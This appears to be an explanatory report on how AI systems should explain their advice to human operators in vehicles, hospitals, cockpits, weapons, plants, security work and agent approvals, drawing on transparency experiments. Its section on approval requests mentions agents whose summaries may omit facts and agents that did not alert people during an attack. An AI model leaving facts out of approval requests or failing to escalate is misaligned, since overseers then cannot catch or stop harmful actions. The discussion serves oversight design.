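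### What the system is doing, why, and what it expects

Researchers who study people working with robots have tested explanations as part of a wider idea they call transparency. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a model with three levels of information, which match what a person needs to do to follow a changing situation: perceive it, understand it and predict what comes next. In the table, software advises someone who controls two unmanned boats.

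| Level | What the operator learns | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing or proposing | Send boat 2 to search the harbour. |
| 2 | Why | Boat 2 is slower than boat 1 but harder to detect. |
| 3 | What the system expects to happen, and how sure it is | Boat 2 should arrive in 11 minutes, or 14 if the fog thickens. |

Only level 2 is an explanation in the strict sense, so a system could provide levels 1 and 3 while its reasoning stayed opaque.

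Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the levels on people who directed unmanned air, ground and sea vehicles. For each mission, software recommended a plan and a backup. Each participant did eight missions with level 1 alone, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three. In three of every eight missions the recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted.

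Performance rose with each increase in information, while workload and response time did not. People were best at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice when they had all three levels of information. The kind of mistake the software made may have helped, because a person who knows that the commander wants secrecy can see the problem at once if the software shows that it chose a boat for its speed.

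The 2018 paper reports a replication by Stowers and colleagues. Performance was again best with the fullest display, but people took longer to decide. Both experiments used simulated missions, and Mercado and colleagues' participants were college students.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) shows more exactly what people gained. In this later experiment, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles in 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds for each. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, students saw only how heavily the software weighted speed, fuel and avoiding detection. In the others, they also saw its calculations and predicted results.

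| | Less information | More information |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 86% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Overall accuracy rose from about 82.5% with the software's advice alone to about 86.5% with the extra information. Students had managed about 83% in practice missions without the software, so the advice seems to have helped only when it came with that information.

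But nearly all the gain came from following correct advice. Students were no better at rejecting wrong advice, even though the fuller display made the software's mistakes visible. If the software had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol was missing from its graph but still on the map. This result could please an employer that wants faster, more accurate work, but it doesn't help one that relies on people to stop the system's errors.

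Tatasciore and colleagues also tested a confidence label, which supporters of proven reliability might prefer to reasons. Half the students saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these meant 90% and 60%. They rejected more of the wrong advice when the label was lower (74%, compared with 64%), but they also followed less of the right advice (87%, compared with 91%). Overall, students who saw the labels did no better than students who didn't. A label with only two values is a crude test, but the result suggests that even accurate confidence scores may mostly exchange one kind of mistake for the other.

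People may also check an explanation less if they expect the system to be right. In an experiment that Gegoff and colleagues published in 2024, participants knew how reliable the software was before each set of missions. More information helped them reject wrong advice from the less reliable software, but not from the more reliable one. This is a serious problem for high-stakes work, where people should use only reliable systems.

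Extra detail can also make an explanation less useful. In the first of two experiments in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, people guided a convoy while software suggested route changes. They knew little about the alternative route. A short reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", made them less complacent and improved their choices. When the software added the age of the report ("Dense fog ahead, 1 hour"), they did no better than people who got no reason. Participants may not have known whether an hour-old report made the fog more or less of a problem.

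In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. The reasons gave little help to anyone, and people who had described themselves as prone to complacency made worse choices when they got them. A reason seems most useful when it gives the operator new information.

### Less time and higher stakes

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, tested whether fuller information helps operators who have little time to work things out themselves. They used the same kind of vehicle missions and gave people either 25 or 12 seconds. With 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately and their workload rose. Fuller information improved accuracy but did not offset the harm done by the shorter time.

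So an explanation can still be worth showing under time pressure if people can take it in at a glance. But it cannot replace the missing time, so a hospital that halved the time for each alert could not compensate by adding reasons to the screen. More time doesn't make up for a poor explanation either, as Cecil and colleagues found when they tested heat maps without a time limit.

Higher stakes make people more careful. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2021), Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues put more money at risk on some vehicle missions than on others. Participants could pay to check the software's advice with a calculator. On high-risk missions they checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, but their workload was higher.

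Fuller information made participants check less often and removed the extra time they otherwise spent on high-risk missions, but it did not make their decisions more accurate. Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit, since people reached equally good decisions with less effort. That is fair for this task, but if the display had contained a mistake that only the calculator could reveal, people who checked less would have missed it more often. A regulator should therefore want to know what operators stop doing when they get an explanation.

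One solution is to let operators ask for detail when they need it, as the European aviation guidance proposes. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which participants who had this choice asked for the fuller display on 41% of missions. They asked more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when the risk was higher. Having the choice did not make them more accurate than always seeing the same display.

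Operators may therefore leave the details unopened even when a mistake would be serious. Anything they must know before taking an irreversible action belongs on the first screen.

In the 2025 studies, fuller information made decisions faster but not more accurate, even when everyone had to see it. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined these results with their earlier ones, they found improvements in accuracy, speed, workload and trust. Fuller information seems to help on average in this kind of task, but a single trial can easily fail to detect the benefit.

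The task also suits explanations unusually well because the user, unlike the nurse with the ward's forecast, can check the advice using only the facts on the screen.

### Diagnosis and emergency care

A doctor who has days to diagnose a suspected cancer has time to use a display that shows the evidence for and against each diagnosis, as Miller proposes, and suggests tests, as Buijsman favours.

In an emergency, the same display could lead to a death. If a patient's heart has stopped, the team needs to see the alarm, the reading that triggered it and the next step. They need the reading because a loose wire can look like a stopped heart, and they can tell which it is by glancing at the patient. The rest of the explanation can wait. The FDA's refusal to exempt time-critical software from device rules reflects the same limit on how much people can review in an emergency.

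The ward's alert falls between the two. With up to eight hours' warning, the nurse has time to measure the man's pulse and breathing rate again but not to study a model. The most useful explanation would give her the latest readings, the time of each, how they have changed since noon and the chance that the alert is right.

Extra time will not make every explanation safe, however. The clinicians whom explanations failed to protect in the JAMA trial were not treating emergencies.

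### Cockpits and air traffic control

Pilots who lose track of an autopilot usually need levels 1 and 3 first. A plain account of what the automation can no longer do may be the most useful of all. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments in safety-critical work. In one line of research, people supervised drones that could report their own abilities, with messages such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path". Participants understood the situation better and had a lower workload.

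A message like that would have suited Flight 447, where the computer stopped protecting the aircraft from a stall. But the crew already had more warnings than they could make sense of, so a new message would have helped only if it had replaced some of them.

Confidence information has had some success with pilots. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, also described in the 2024 paper, a system advised pilots on dealing with ice in flight. Those who saw a continually updated graph of its confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability, just as the students were less prone to it with the lower label. But the pilots who saw the graph also followed good advice less often, because many rejected any advice that came with low confidence.

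An air traffic controller can often check a tool's suggestion against the predicted paths of the aircraft if she has time. The tool might also learn how she usually keeps aircraft apart and suggest the same kind of move. For example, if she normally turns the aircraft behind, the tool would suggest that rather than changing the height of the one in front. She would recognise the move and need little explanation.

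Suggestions in a controller's own style could save time, but she might accept an unsafe one out of habit. The tool would have to explain itself most when it had found a better solution that she would never have tried. A fair test would count how often controllers accepted wrong suggestions in their own style, as well as how often they agreed. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues includes an experiment in which participants acted as controllers and accepted or rejected advice on conflicts. But the experts tested in the reviewed studies were nuclear operators, airline pilots and drivers, so the evidence for working controllers is thin.

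### Weapons engagement

An attack cannot be undone, but the time available to decide on one varies widely. An officer planning a strike on a building may have days, while a ship's crew facing an incoming missile may have seconds.

Campaigners and diplomats often ask for "meaningful human control" over weapons. Liu and Xu (2025) write in *Human-controllable AI* that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and that it still has no agreed definition. One version they cite requires that people can make informed choices in adequate time. Liu and Xu would let AI decide low-risk matters alone, require supervision for medium-risk ones, and limit AI to a supporting role in high-risk ones, including the use of autonomous weapons.

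The requirement for adequate time is the most useful part. If an operator has five seconds to approve an attack, a list of the features that made the software label a vehicle as hostile gives her only the appearance of control. The sensor picture and any evidence against the label, such as signs of civilians, may help her more. If she can safely wait, the display should make waiting as easy as approving. Where the defence has only seconds, commanders have to decide beforehand when and where the system may fire.

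There is little direct evidence on what to show her, but there is reason to doubt that responsibility for lives makes people resist bad advice. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* describes a simulation in which researchers first showed participants pictures of innocent civilians, including children. Participants then made a choice and heard a robot agree or disagree at random. When it disagreed, they changed their minds about two-thirds of the time. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices about 50%. A simulation can't reproduce the responsibility of a real attack, but a supplier who claims that grave decisions keep operators alert should have to prove it.

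### Plants, grids and buildings

The best evidence from trained operators comes from nuclear power. In *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. In two experiments, the displays showed what the automation was doing to particular parts of the plant, next to those parts on the screen. In the second, operators also learned what had failed and why, partly through spoken messages.

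van de Merwe and colleagues report that this kind of display reduced workload, sped up responses to faults and helped operators notice when something was going wrong. Operators also reported a better grasp of the situation when they learned the cause of a failure, but not when they learned only what had failed. Here, then, a reason added something that a description of events did not.

The results were less encouraging in a third experiment, in which the automation ran the start-up of the whole plant and separate screens showed its current steps, its history and what it would do next. With these screens, operators responded to faults no better than without them, noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked the system's information less often. This may be because they were watching the automation instead of the plant. Operators can read an explanation beside the valve it concerns without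 looking away from the valve, as they must to read a separate screen.

Protective equipment on a power grid disconnects a faulty line in a fraction of a second, before an operator could read an explanation. The operator needs the explanation afterwards, when she has to decide whether to reconnect the line. She needs to know what the equipment detected, what it switched off and which other lines may now overload.

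Building control has lower stakes and slower feedback. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (Zech, Hammes and colleagues, 2026) draws on two projects that use AI to control heating and lighting. Dangerous failures are rare, but wasted energy can't be recovered. A room may take hours to respond to a new setting, so a manager can't quickly tell whether the system was right. Managers are also legally responsible for safety and comfort, and have to answer to tenants.

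Zech and colleagues argue that managers need reasons and a manual override, because they will switch off a system they don't trust. The argument is based on experience rather than a trial, and it concerns whether managers accept the system, not whether they make better decisions. It still shows why explanations are needed even when the stakes are low. Managers can also make more use of an explanation than pilots can, because they have more time to look into a problem such as a cold office.

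### Security alerts

The invented analyst with 240 alerts would want to know which kind of explanation is worth her time. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) tested four kinds on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person sorted 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation, into real threats, harmless oddities and false alarms.

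| What people saw | Right decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactuals, with sliders to try other values | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar, with written reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

People were most accurate when they could open the reasons whenever they wanted. They were almost as accurate with counterfactuals, but these were the most tiring and would take 18 minutes longer than written reasons over 240 alerts. People read the written reasons quickest, but some novices accepted them uncritically.

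Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the results preliminary. Each percentage comes from 96 decisions, so the gap between 78% and 82% is about four decisions. Nobody sorted alerts without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations improved on the AI's advice alone. It supports showing confidence first and reasons on request, but a company would need a larger trial before making that a rule.

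Chowdhury and Tanvir's proposed rule would change which alerts the analyst passes on. They tested it on recorded network traffic, with software making every decision. A threshold of a 9% chance of attack led to far lower losses than a threshold of 70%. But their calculation treats every false alarm as equally harmful, and in a busy office each one does more harm as the number of alarms grows. If the lower threshold doubled her work to 480 alerts, she would have one minute for each, and a 45-second explanation would leave 15 seconds for the case. The best threshold therefore depends on how many people are on duty, and an explanation of a single alert can't show her that.

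### Agents that ask for approval

A software agent may ask a person for permission before it deletes a file, sends a message or spends money. The operator's time for these requests is limited too. Suppose an agent makes 120 requests a day and its operator spends 20 seconds on each, or 40 minutes in all. If 110 of them concern easily reversible steps, the company could let the agent take those steps without asking, much as Liu and Xu suggest for low-risk matters. The operator could then spend four minutes on each of the other ten.

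An agent's steps can be harmless individually but harmful in combination. Reading a customer list and sending an email may each look routine, but together they could leak the list. So a request for approval to send the email should also show what the agent has read since the last approval.

How often operators approve requests is a poor measure of whether they are paying attention. If one of the 120 requests is harmful, an operator who approves everything is right 99% of the time but misses the harmful one. A company could instead plant harmful requests in a test version and count how many the operator refuses. By the 3/n rule, she would have to refuse all of 60 planted requests to show that she misses fewer than one in 20.

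The three levels suggest what to put in a request. The operator needs to know the exact action, including the file, recipient or amount. She needs to know the reason for it, especially the instruction that the agent thinks authorises it. She also needs to know the expected result and whether anyone can reverse it. For a payment, the first screen might show "Pay £4,200 to a new supplier. Invoice received by email today. No matching order. The bank cannot recall the payment." Knowing that there is no matching order helps her more than a paragraph on why the agent considers the invoice genuine.

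Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should fill in the action and the facts about it in an approval request, because an agent's summary may leave something out. In the attack on Hugging Face, hardly any agents considered alerting a person, so a system that relies on the agent to decide when to ask for approval would have missed nearly all of them. The software therefore has to block the action until somebody approves it.

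### What to show before, during and after

Operators can get much of an explanation before or after the moment of decision. Before a shift, they can learn how a system works and how it fails, and afterwards they can study the reasons for its decisions without time pressure. In the table, T marks an entry based on at least one trial with people doing that kind of task, usually in a simulation, and J marks an entry based on judgement.

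| Setting | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital diagnosis | Accuracy for similar patients (J) | Evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the best next test (J) | Test results and final diagnosis (J) |
| Emergency care | What each alarm means, and how often it is false (J) | The alarm, the reading behind it and the next step (J) | Full reasons, compared with what the team saw (J) |
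| Cockpit | Practice at taking over (J) | Current confidence (T); what the automation is doing and can no longer do (J) | Full record of what it did and why (J) |
| Air traffic control | How the tool chooses its advice (J) | Predicted paths and time left (J) | Reasons for unusual or rejected advice (J) |
| Planning for unmanned vehicles | Reliability on this kind of mission (J) | The plan, the reasons and the expected result (T) | Whether the plan worked (J) |
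| Weapons engagement | Where and when the system may fire (J) | Sensor picture, evidence against the target and time left (J) | Full record for investigators (J) |
| Nuclear plant | Practice with failed automation (J) | What the automation is doing to each part, and why something failed (T) | The whole sequence of events (J) |
| Power grid | What the equipment will disconnect by itself (J) | What it switched off, and what may overload next (J) | The cause of the fault (J) |
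| Buildings | Limits on temperature and energy use (J) | The planned change and a manual override (J) | Reasons, energy used and complaints (J) |
| Security alerts | Cost of a missed attack and of a false alarm (J) | Confidence first, with reasons on request (T, but only against other explanations) | Which alerts were real (J) |
| Software agents | What the agent may do unasked (J) | Exact action, authority for it, expected result and whether anyone can reverse it (J) | A log of every step (J) |
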